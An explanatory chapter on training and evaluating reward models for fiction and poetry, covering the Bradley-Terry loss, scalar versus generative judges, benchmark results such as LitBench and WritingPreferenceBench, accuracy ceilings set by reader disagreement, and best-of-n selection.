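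This is a quick way to build a large dataset, but most of the labels are assumptions about what people would prefer. The team checked the assumptions behind the rewriting and the guided continuations on only 20 examples each. Where a language model labelled the pairs, the reward model will learn that model's preferences.

The guided continuations did deal with a problem that any builder may face. When the team paired human stories with machine-written ones, training converged quickly but the reward model was poor. The two kinds of text differ so much on the surface that a network can tell them apart without learning anything about what makes a story good. The texts in a pair should be as alike as possible in everything except quality, which is also why length should be balanced.

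### The Bradley-Terry loss

To fit a reward model to the pairs, the builder looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and σ, the logistic function, turns the gap between them into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If r₁ is the score of the text that the reader picked, the loss for that comparison is

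−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

with the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the scores made the reader's choice very likely, and large when they made it unlikely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences between scores.

If the winner of a pair currently scores 1.4 and the loser 0.4, the gap is 1, so the reward model gives the reader's actual choice a 73% chance, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. The slope of the loss, −(1 − σ(r₁ − r₂)), sets the direction and size of the update. Here it is −0.27, so training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, each with a strength of 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, the scores would become 1.427 and 0.373, and the chance would rise to 74%. In a real network, the step changes the parameters that produce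 the scores, so it also shifts the scores of other texts with similar features. This is why the finished model can score stories that nobody has compared.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Chance given to the reader's choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push always equals the probability that the reward model gave to the text the reader rejected, so the gap between two scores settles at a size that matches how people voted. Suppose 100 readers compare the same two poems and 73 pick the first. When the first poem scores 1 point higher, each of those 73 choices widens the gap with a push of 0.27, for a total of 19.7. Each of the other 27 choices narrows it with a push of 0.73, also for a total of 19.7, so the gap stays at 1.

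LitBench has only one verdict for each pair, without the margin of victory. A win by 14 votes to 10 is therefore the same in training as a win by 2,000 to 10. The reward model can still learn that some kinds of story win more reliably than others, but only from many similar pairs. A builder who pays several readers to judge the same pair should keep every individual choice, because the split in their votes helps determine how far apart the two scores should be, and a majority verdict leaves it out.

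### Why only differences between scores matter

Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. The same is true of adding a different number for each prompt, because readers only compare texts written for the same prompt. The loss would stay the same, for example, if every poem about a harbour gained five points and every ghost story lost five. A harbour poem with a score of 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a ghost story with a score of 1, and a rule such as "publish anything above 2" has no sound basis. A builder who needs a fixed zero can have the reference model write several texts for the prompt and subtract their average score from the score of the text being judged. The result shows how that text compares with the reference model's usual work on the prompt, but not whether it is good.

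The gap between two texts' scores gives the predicted chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The size of the gap depends on how consistently readers choose as well as on the quality of the texts. When readers split 55 to 45, the matching gap is only 0.2. If readers choose carelessly or have different tastes, the scores end up close together even when some texts are much better than others.

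### What the formula assumes about readers

Under the formula, the win rates for some pairs determine the win rates for others that nobody has compared. If story A beats story B 73% of the time, and B beats story C 73% of the time, A's score must be 1 higher than B's, and B's 1 higher than C's. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so A must beat C 88% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7 to 1, and 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.3, which corresponds to 88%.

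The exact shape of the curve hardly matters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if the random error in a comparison has a logistic distribution with a scale of one. Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, predicts 89% instead of 88% from the same two majorities. The assumption both models share, that each text has a single value, matters more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the Bradley-Terry model also treats comparisons as independent and ignores who made them, and that real preferences often break these assumptions.

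*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests for a weaker requirement, strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. In the example, that means at least 73% of the time. Every model that gives each text a single score and adds independent error of the same kind meets this requirement, so data that clearly violate it rule out all such models.

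*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that a reader's preferences can form a cycle when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, a reader might choose by the prose unless one plot is much better than the other. Story A has the best plot and the plainest prose, story C has the weakest plot and the finest prose, and story B is in the middle on both. The reader prefers B to A and C to B for the prose, but prefers A to C because the difference in plot is too large to ignore. Each choice is sensible, but no set of scores can reproduce all three. Pooling readers with different tastes can also produce a cycle, even if each reader is consistent.

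Similar texts cause another problem that is important in creative writing. Suppose readers are evenly divided between a sea story and a ghost story. An editor then improves one sentence of the sea story, and 95% of readers prefer the new version. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new version must also beat the ghost story 95% of the time. But few readers who preferred the ghost story would change their minds over one sentence. An improvement can be small and still win a near-unanimous vote between two drafts because it is easy to see. Mixing pairs of edited drafts with pairs of unrelated stories will therefore teach the reward model to exaggerate the value of small edits.

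It is uncertain how often readers of fiction break the assumption, and LitBench can't settle the question because it relies on vote totals. If C has more votes than B and B has more than A, then C must have more than A, so any cycles in readers' preferences disappeared when Reddit added up the votes. Chawla and colleagues found violations in the choices of seven language models, including choices between jokes, and a single ordering could explain almost none of the sets of choices they tested. That is a reason for caution about pairs labelled by a language model, but it isn't evidence about people. A builder who collects new comparisons can check directly by having readers compare all three pairs within some groups of three texts and measuring how far the results depart from the formula.

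For data that fail the check, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, a general preference model that represents each text by several numbers and can reproduce cycles. The texts may then have no overall ranking, which makes it unclear what "the best of these drafts" means. A scalar score is a simplification, but it always produces a ranking, and a rough approximation is enough for most pairs.

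### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model, the kind Ziegler and colleagues built, is a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The builder trains all its parameters with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model scores each story in a pair separately. Fein and colleagues used 128 pairs for each training step, so a single pass through LitBench takes about 340 steps. On a machine with eight Nvidia A40 processors, training took about three hours for a model with one billion parameters and up to a day for one with eight billion. Stanford recommends only one pass through data of this kind, because the same text appears in several pairs and the model can start to memorise it.

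A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token. The network reads both stories, labelled A and B, and training raises the probability of the letter that matches the readers' choice. The builder has to shuffle the order, since language models tend to favour one position. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct choice, but the network doesn't have to give each story a separate score. It could therefore learn to prefer one story to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, although nothing in LitBench would teach it such a cycle.

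The reward model can also write an explanation before giving its verdict. The team trained this version on explanations written by GPT-4.1. The team also tested language models that had not been trained on LitBench.

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit's votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative, verdict only, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative, with written reasoning, trained on LitBench | 72% |
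| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no training on LitBench | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, no training on LitBench | 70% |
| Small open models, no training on LitBench | 56–60% |

Written reasoning thus lowered accuracy by about six points, and even the larger models that used it reached only 74%. Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories, though it helps in mathematics and on some general tests of reward models. But the reward models learned from explanations written by GPT-4.1, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning in general lowers accuracy. GPT-4.1 agreed with the voters only 70% of the time, and a reward model that learned to copy its reasoning may have picked up its mistakes. The training method also gave little weight to the verdict. If an explanation runs to 200 tokens, the letter giving the verdict makes up about half a percent of what the network is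 learning to predict.

The usual way to train a reward model's reasoning is to let it write its own critique and reward it when its verdict is correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* that when there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses will be right half the time, and training then rewards whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. To address this, they use 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques. A helper network learns from these to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and the reward model earns extra reward for covering them correctly, provided that its verdict is also right.

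On the LitBench test, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 67.0% before any of this training. Rewarding correct verdicts alone left it at 66.7%, and the full method raised it to 69.6%. Better supervision of the reasoning therefore helped, but 69.6% is still well below 78%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because LitBench supplied only part of a 60,000-pair training mixture that also covered subjects such as code, mathematics and safety. Nobody has yet shown that written reasoning beats a plain score at predicting which stories Reddit users prefer.

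*UniCreative* (2026) offers another argument for generative models, which is that a judge that works out criteria for each request is harder for a policy to exploit, for instance by writing at greater length. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a model to discuss coherence, originality and emotional engagement before choosing between two continuations of a story, so a builder can read the discussion when a verdict looks wrong. But the explanation may not be reliable. When Li and colleagues trained their 12-billion-parameter model without the reward for good critiques, 26% of its correct verdicts came with a critique that mostly missed the main arguments in the human one. With the reward, 17% did. Both figures come from a test of general assistants in which another language model judged the critiques, and there is little reason to expect better results for poetry.

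The two types differ more in the compute needed to use them than in the compute needed to train them. To find the best of 16 drafts, a scalar reward model reads each draft once. A generative one that compares every pair has to make 120 comparisons, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders to cancel out its position bias. A knockout tournament reduces this to 15 comparisons, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best draft. A model that also explains its choices has to generate each explanation one token at a time. Li and colleagues report about 270 to 305 tokens per comparison for theirs, so the tournament would require over 4,000 tokens of criticism.

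A scalar model is the sensible starting point for a builder with tens of thousands of comparisons, because it matched the best generative model in accuracy and needs much less compute to rank many drafts. A generative model that gives only a verdict is a reasonable choice for a small budget, since in LitBench versions with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters were about as accurate as larger ones. For a builder with no comparisons, the only option in the table is a strong general-purpose model. LitBench tested general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

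### How the reward model did on new stories

The 78% figure is for stories by people on Reddit, but a reward model is meant to judge what a policy writes. Fein and colleagues also tested their best scalar model on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 46 paid readers in the United States and Britain, split so that 10 to 13 judged each pair, compared the highest- and lowest-scoring stories. Readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. The published version gives 56.4% and 43.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the judges without special training, did no better than chance.

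The team took this as confirmation that its reward model works on new stories, but acknowledged much room for improvement. The preference seems real, though a few hundred choices on 40 prompts cannot measure it very precisely. It is also surprisingly small, since a 57% majority corresponds to a gap of only about 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. These were the best and worst of 64 stories by the reward model's own scores, so they should have been among the easiest pairs to get right.

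Part of the drop comes from a change in what the percentage measures. On Reddit, the reward model had to match the combined votes of many people, but here it had to match each reader's individual choice. If every reader independently had a 57% chance of choosing the favourite on every pair, a majority of 11 readers would choose it about 68% of the time. It may therefore be fairer to compare the 78% with a figure in the high sixties.

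Readers may also see little difference between two stories by the same kind of model. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before writing with stories by models that do not. Its seven readers preferred the reasoning models' stories in 55% of their overall choices. A panel of AI judges, asked about five aspects of the same stories, favoured them 89% of the time. Near-even votes are apparently common for machine-written fiction, and AI judges can favour one side far more often than human readers do.

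The remaining explanation is the most worrying for anyone building a reward model. This one was trained on stories by amateur writers and the votes of Reddit users, then used to predict which machine-written stories a different group of readers would prefer. The qualities that separate a good forum story from a dull one may not separate two competent stories by GPT-4.1. In further results that support this explanation, the published version reports that Fein and colleagues tested the same reward model on five other collections of writing comparisons, largely of edited drafts and text by language models. It scored 67% on one of them, which had only 301 pairs, and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would give 50%.

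The experiments don't show how much each of these causes contributed. To find out, a builder could have the same paid readers judge a sample of the original Reddit pairs. If they agreed with the reward model much more often on those than on the machine-written pairs, the texts would be the problem, and the builder could fix it by collecting comparisons of stories written by the policy. If they agreed no more often, the reward model would have learned Reddit's taste rather than theirs, and the builder would need comparisons from the people who will read the stories.

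## Testing the reward model and working out its highest possible accuracy

Fein and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with only 57% of paid readers' choices between machine-written stories. Even a perfect judge might not have done much better, because no single verdict can match every reader when readers disagree. Developers therefore need to work out the highest accuracy possible given that disagreement before calling a score good or bad.

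### The ceiling that disagreement sets

A judge is most accurate when it chooses the text that most readers prefer. If a share p of readers prefers poem A to poem B, the highest possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p. The accuracy ceiling is the average of this figure over all pairs.

Builders of reward models rarely know p, the share of all readers who prefer a given text in a pair, because only a few readers judge each pair. They can still bound the highest possible accuracy if they know κ, the measure of agreement between readers. Let m be the margin of the vote, |2p − 1|, which is 0 for an even split, 0.28 for a 64–36 split and 1 for a unanimous vote. The highest possible accuracy on the pair is then (1 + m)/2.

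Two random readers make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + m²)/2. If chance agreement is one half, κ is twice the observed agreement minus 1, and this makes κ the average of m² over all the pairs. The ceiling depends on the average of m itself. Because m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so the average margin is at least κ. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average margin is at most √κ. Therefore

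(1 + κ)/2 ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √κ)/2.

For the general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, κ was 0.08, so the reward model's highest possible accuracy is between 54% and 64%. It is 54% if readers are unanimous on 8% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 64% if they split 64 to 36 on every pair. For the experts, κ was 0.41, and the highest possible accuracy is between about 70% and 82%.

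The lower limit equals the rate at which two readers agree. A model can exceed this rate, which people often treat as the maximum, because an ideal judge always picks the text that most readers like, while a second reader sometimes has an unusual preference. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, makes the same point about labels for emotions in text. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) reports a simulation with heavy marking errors in which two markers agreed with each other at 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the essays' true scores agreed with the markers' average at 0.89.

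The formula assumes that chance agreement is one half, which is reasonable for two drafts by the same policy. This assumption doesn't quite fit the pairs that produced these values of κ, because each pair compared a human excerpt with an AI one and the experts usually chose the human one. For such pairs, a builder should replace κ in the formula with twice the observed agreement minus 1. The ceiling then becomes 77–87% for the experts and 55–66% for the general readers. Nobody has measured whether either group would agree as much about two drafts by the same policy.

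The calculation also assumes that readers choose independently, that they cannot declare a tie, and that the reward model has no information about whose choice it is predicting. A model given data on a particular reader's taste could exceed the calculated maximum.

### How majority votes raise it

Many tests score the reward model against a majority vote, which is easier to predict than one person's choice because a majority picks the more popular text more often than a single reader does. If 64% of readers prefer poem A to poem B, the majority of three randomly chosen readers will pick A 70% of the time, and the majority of eleven will pick it 83% of the time.

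| Agreement between readers | Ceiling against one reader | Ceiling against a majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.41 | 70–82% | 70–99% |
| κ = 0.08 | 54–64% | 54–83% |

The lower limits stay where they were because extra votes can't help with an evenly split pair. Whichever text wins, it wins by luck.

Small groups of readers can also make the ceiling look too high if a builder estimates it by averaging the winning share of the votes on each pair. If every pair is a toss-up, the true ceiling is 50%. But three readers judging each pair will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average winning share will be 75%. The rate at which two readers agree doesn't have this bias, which is a good reason to start from it.

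More elaborate estimates don't remove the uncertainty. Inoshita applied several statistical methods to a collection in which an average of 3.4 people had labelled each text with emotions. With seven categories, the estimated minimum error rate for any classifier ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the method. Inoshita also split the labellers into two groups, using one to estimate the highest possible accuracy and the other to score the classifier, so that the same chance votes did not affect both.

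### A test on which most judges scored near 50%

In *Beyond Correctness* (2025, revised January 2026), Ying, Li and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise good writing when neither text contains obvious mistakes. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing teachers outlined tasks in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt was for a poem presenting a grandmother's broken refrigerator as a guardian of family memories. Twenty language models wrote five texts for each prompt, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for faulty grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

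Eleven trained annotators then scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic and 3 meant creative and fit to publish. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ too much. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones averaged 1.6.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages, and fourteen general-purpose language models averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative work may require such reasoning.

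The gap between the reasoning and scalar models is much smaller than the 81.8% suggests, because that score belongs to a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. Two other reasoning models in the same family scored between 50% and 63%. Averaging all three over both languages, as the team did for the scalar models, gives 64.6% and reduces the lead over the scalar models from 29 points to 12. Without RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the lead falls to about 5 points. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, which is far above chance over 1,200 pairs.

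Even the outstanding result is doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same model at 59.8% on the English pairs, 22 points lower. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large, so either the two teams ran the model differently or one of the figures is wrong. The model's original score of 85.9% on English scripts is also odd. Nearly all the other models' scores imply that the test contains 23 pairs of English scripts, and the closest scores a model can get on 23 pairs are 82.6% and 87.0%.

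The results table probably also contains a copying error, because AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Leaving out one of these rows raises the average for scalar models only to 53.5%, so their generally poor result still holds.

### Poetry, scripts and length

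Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much accuracy varies between genres, with scalar models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where the scores imply a test of about 11 pairs, with one model getting 2 right and another getting 9. A model that guessed at random would score at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about one time in fifteen.

For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. That is 3 percentage points for the 1,200 English pairs, 20 points for the 25 or so pairs of English poems, and 30 points for 11 pairs. To measure a reward model's accuracy on poetry to within 5 points, a builder needs about 400 pairs of poems.

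Some of the differences between genres are probably real. All fourteen general-purpose judges scored at least 50% on the English poems, with a median of 68%. Thirteen of them scored below 50% on the English scripts, and three got only 4 of the 23 pairs right. Random guessing would get 4 or fewer right about once in 770 attempts. The judges seem to share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators', but they all judged the same 23 pairs, and the results might be different on another set.

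The pairs also differ in length more than the team's description suggests. Preferred English texts average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, but the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. The standard deviation is about 1,800 words for the preferred texts and 590 for the rejected. A few very long preferred texts account for much of the difference in averages. A rule that always picks the longer text might therefore beat many of the reward models, but Ying and colleagues don't report a score for such a rule.

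The highest possible accuracy is hard to determine. Requiring two of three annotators to agree excludes a pair only when at least one of them gave both texts the same score, since three people who cannot tie always produce a majority. The minimum gap in scores is a stricter condition and should have removed many pairs that were hard to choose between. But the same annotators supplied the scores used to select the pairs and to label them, and some large gaps will have arisen by chance, so new readers would agree with the labels less often than the original annotators did. Measuring the highest possible accuracy would require showing a sample of the pairs to new readers.

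The benchmark includes CVs, meeting minutes, product manuals and advertisements as well as poems, stories and scripts, so a reward model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it judges literature.

### How newer judges did on the same pairs

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (June 2026) tested newer language models as judges on 263 of these pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted how often a judge chose a different text when the order changed.

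| Judge (June 2026) | Accuracy | Choices reversed by changing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking switched on | 64% | 21% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% |

With 263 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so most of these judges are hard to rank. None did nearly as well as the annotators, and Qwen3-32B did at least as well as Qwen3-Max, a model from the same family.

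The last column helps explain the accuracy figures. A judge that chooses the first text in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. The same is true if it chooses the second text both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did one or the other on 62% of pairs. Its overall accuracy was 58%, so it must have been right on roughly 72% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. GPT-5.2 was right on only about 55% of such pairs. A builder can therefore get more reliable verdicts from some judges by asking once in each order and discarding verdicts that change, but this leaves many pairs without a verdict.

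A judge that gives consistent verdicts can still disagree with people. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (September 2026) reports that a language-model judge kept its verdict on creative quality in 83% of cases when the order of the texts changed, but matched human reviewers on only 12 of 30 pairs (40%). The reviewers could declare a tie, so guessing would score less than 50%, and 30 pairs with one reviewer each is a very small test. On whether a text had followed its instructions, the same judge matched the reviewers on 19 of the 30 pairs.

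The wording of the question can also change the result. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026), models given further training after learning to predict text passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better, but all of them failed when asked which was more creative. Both of the original models, without the further training, passed on the creativity question. A builder who tests a judge with one question should also use that question in training.

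In October 2026, Li and colleagues published scores for six openly available reward models on LitBench's Reddit stories. The scores ranged from 57% to 70%, and UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, scored highest. On WQ-Arena, another collection of writing comparisons, the same six models scored between 53% and 59%. The best model that Li and colleagues trained scored 65% there.

None of these figures covers the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, and the large AI companies publish very little about how accurate their own reward models are on fiction or poetry. These companies may have better judges than any in these tables, particularly if they have collected comparisons from skilled readers. The published scores are good evidence that open reward models from 2025 and 2026 judge creative writing poorly, but weak evidence of how accurate a reward model could be.

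### Choosing the best of four stories

StoryRMB, which Xia and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether a judge can pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. GPT-4o was the most accurate existing model, picking correctly in 66.3% of the 1,133 sets. Grok 3 reached 62.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.8%, and the best existing scalar reward model 49.7%.

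Xia and colleagues also tested StoryReward, their model trained on 100,000 story pairs assembled largely automatically. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for Qwen3-8B itself. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.4%, below both GPT-4o and Grok 3. Both versions were trained on the same pairs, so the starting model evidently matters a great deal, although the team also used different learning rates.

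These percentages are not directly comparable with those from tests that use pairs. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough conversion, assuming the judge finds the three rejected stories equally good. If a judge picks the right story out of four with probability a, its odds of preferring that story to any one of the rejected stories are 3a/(1 − a). GPT-4o's 66.3% corresponds to odds of 5.9 to 1, or about 86% on a pair, and StoryReward's 75% corresponds to 90%. Both are far above any credible result on WritingPreferenceBench.

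The way the team chose the winners probably explains much of the difference. In 509 of the sets, one story came from a person on Reddit and the other three from language models. The team assumed that the human story was the best, asked annotators to confirm this, and dropped the 91 sets where the annotators were unsure. In the other 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories, and four more language models ranked them. In the 230 sets where those rankings disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories from scratch. In the remaining 394, people only checked the models' ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide.

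Checking a ranking is quicker than making one, but a person who sees the models' answer first is likely to accept it in a close case. Another result suggests that seeing the models' answer influenced the labels. Xia and colleagues used a standard method of scoring stories with a language model, which picked the preferred story in 94% of the sets written entirely by machines and 54% of the sets that included a human story. No test of literary taste among people has found agreement anywhere near 94%, so the method was probably matching the preferences of other language models.

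Existing reward models did much worse on the sets with a human story, and Xia and colleagues conclude that they tend to favour machine-written stories. This would also explain why four reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The lowest score, 14.9% over 1,133 sets, was too far below 25% to be bad luck. One of the four, WQRM, was designed to judge writing quality. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026) describes a similar bias in a language-model judge whose scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity tested. The judge was not told which stories were machine-written.

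StoryReward did better on the human stories, but it may partly have learned to recognise them. In its training pairs, a human original always ranked above its damaged rewrite. The stories the Qwen version selected also had more very short and very long sentences than those the annotators preferred. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may be using this human-like unevenness as a sign of quality. StoryReward lagged on the all-machine sets, which are closest to the task of comparing a policy's drafts.

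### Whether written reasoning helps

The published comparisons point in different directions.

| Comparison | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues, July 2025: models trained on Reddit votes | 78% | 72% |
| Ying and colleagues, January 2026: scalar and generative reward models | 52.7% | 64.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, June 2026: Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 61.6% | 63.9% |

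The comparison by Ying and colleagues is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models also differed in their training data and starting points. Among the general-purpose judges in the same study, reasoning models had no advantage. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English, compared with 68.7% for Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason. The drop that Fein and colleagues found may have occurred because their reward models copied GPT-4.1's explanations, including its mistakes.

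Chen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by testing the same network with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which is well within the margin of error for 263 pairs. But across all the long documents in their test, including research reports and medical reviews, it lowered the model's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%.

A judge's accuracy may depend more on what it reasons about than on whether it reasons. Fein and colleagues found that judges' verdicts on LitBench were correct 14.8% more often when their explanations discussed plot. Most other features of the explanations made little difference. This is only a correlation, since judges may discuss plot more often when one story's plot is obviously better.

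Xu and colleagues jointly trained two networks, one to write a list of criteria for each prompt and the other to apply the list to both texts. In February 2026, their system reached 63.2% accuracy on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench and got 20 of the 25 pairs of poems right. An earlier system of the same kind, without the joint training, scored 60.3%. In the October experiments by Li and colleagues, a 12-billion-parameter model trained directly on preferences scored 69.3% on LitBench, which contains Reddit stories, and 61.8% on WQ-Arena. Rewarding the same model for critiques that covered the points people would raise increased accuracy by 0.3 points on LitBench, to 69.6%, and by 3.4 points on WQ-Arena, to 65.2%.

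Differences in how people made the choices could explain this pattern. Reddit users vote for a story because they enjoyed it, and many have probably never put their reasons into words. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench were trained to score each text on a list of criteria, such as whether the characters were consistent and whether the dialogue suited them. A judge that works through criteria does much the same, so it is more likely to agree with them. The texts also differ, since LitBench uses stories by amateurs and WritingPreferenceBench uses only machine-written texts.

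No one has tested this explanation. A proper test would train the same network on the same comparisons twice, once with written reasoning and once without, and measure the accuracy of both versions on pairs that one group of readers judged quickly and another judged with a list of criteria. Until someone does this, builders have no strong reason to expect reasoning to raise accuracy on stories or poems, and should measure its effect on accuracy using their own readers' judgments. The same problem applies to the judges that teams have built for actual training runs.

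### How to read an accuracy figure

Suppose a supplier offers a reward model for poetry and reports an accuracy of 66% on 400 pairs of poems, each labelled with the majority choice of three general readers. A builder can check the figure as follows.

1. Find the score for guessing and for the simplest rules. Guessing gives 50% here, but always choosing the longer poem might give 60%. The reward model would then be only 6 points better than a word count.

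2. Work out the margin of error. For 66% on 400 pairs it is about 5 points, so the true figure probably lies between 61% and 71%.

3. Calculate the ceiling from the readers' agreement. If two readers made the same choice 58% of the time, the ceiling against one reader is between 58% and 70%. Against a majority of three it is between 58% and 78%. A score of 66% is therefore respectable, and it also shows that the true ceiling is probably not at the bottom of that range.

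4. Ask who wrote the poems, and separate the results by source. Perhaps 200 pairs were published poems, on which the model scored 74%, and 200 were drafts by a language model, on which it scored 58%. Only the second figure is relevant to training a policy, and its margin of error is 7 points.

5. Check that the supplier reversed the order of the texts if the judge reads both at once, and that the people and the judge answered the same question. Check also that no language model helped to choose the winners.

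6. Repeat the ceiling calculation for the pairs that matter. If readers agreed on only 53% of the drafts, the ceiling against a majority of three is at most 68%. The model's 58% is then 8 points above guessing out of a possible 18. Even a perfect reward model would add only about 10 more, so the builder may gain more by finding readers who agree with one another, or by pairing drafts that differ more, than by buying a larger model.

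## Using the reward model to select and train

A reward model that picks the better of two poems only 60% of the time can still improve what readers see, because a developer can use it to score many drafts. The simplest method is to generate several drafts with the policy (the model that writes the text) and publish the highest-scoring one, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer can also train the policy to write high-scoring text on the first attempt. With either method, the reward model's accuracy determines how much of the rise in score is a real rise in quality.

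### Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-n, the policy writes n drafts for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the reader gets only the draft with the top score. The method works even when the builder can't change the policy's parameters, and a builder who dislikes the results can stop using it. But with n = 16, every published poem takes sixteen times as much computation to write.

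Selection changes which poems readers are likely to see, so it produces a KL divergence from the reference model just as training does. The usual formula, with the natural logarithm, is

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n.

When the reward model picks the best of n = 16 drafts, a poem that outscores everything else the policy could write becomes sixteen times more probable, so its log probability rises by log 16, or 2.77 nats. Most winning drafts gain a little less. The average gain over winning drafts is 15/16 of a nat lower, or about 1.8 nats, and this average is the KL divergence from the original policy.

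Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many drafts it writes. The formula overstates the divergence in that case because the drafts repeat. Poems and stories almost never repeat word for word, so the formula is nearly exact for them. If no poem has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

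The divergence grows slowly with n, so selection can't move the output as far from the original model as training can. Best-of-n would need about 1,100 drafts to match the 6 nats of the policy Ziegler and colleagues trained to write descriptive text, and about 60,000 to match the 10 nats of the one they trained to write happy text.

The best of 16 drafts, as chosen by the reward model, scores higher than a fresh draft 94% of the time. Each of the 17 drafts is equally likely to have the top score, so the fresh one has it one time in 17. Beirami and colleagues proved that this rate, n/(n + 1) for the best of n drafts, is the highest possible. A reward model that assigned scores at random would reach the same rate, so the rate is not evidence that readers will prefer the selected drafts.

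### What accuracy buys

To estimate the gain for readers, suppose that every draft has a quality, meaning the value that readers place on it on average, and that quality and score both follow a bell curve across the policy's drafts. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if the scores track quality perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The chance that the reward model puts two random drafts in their true order is then

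accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

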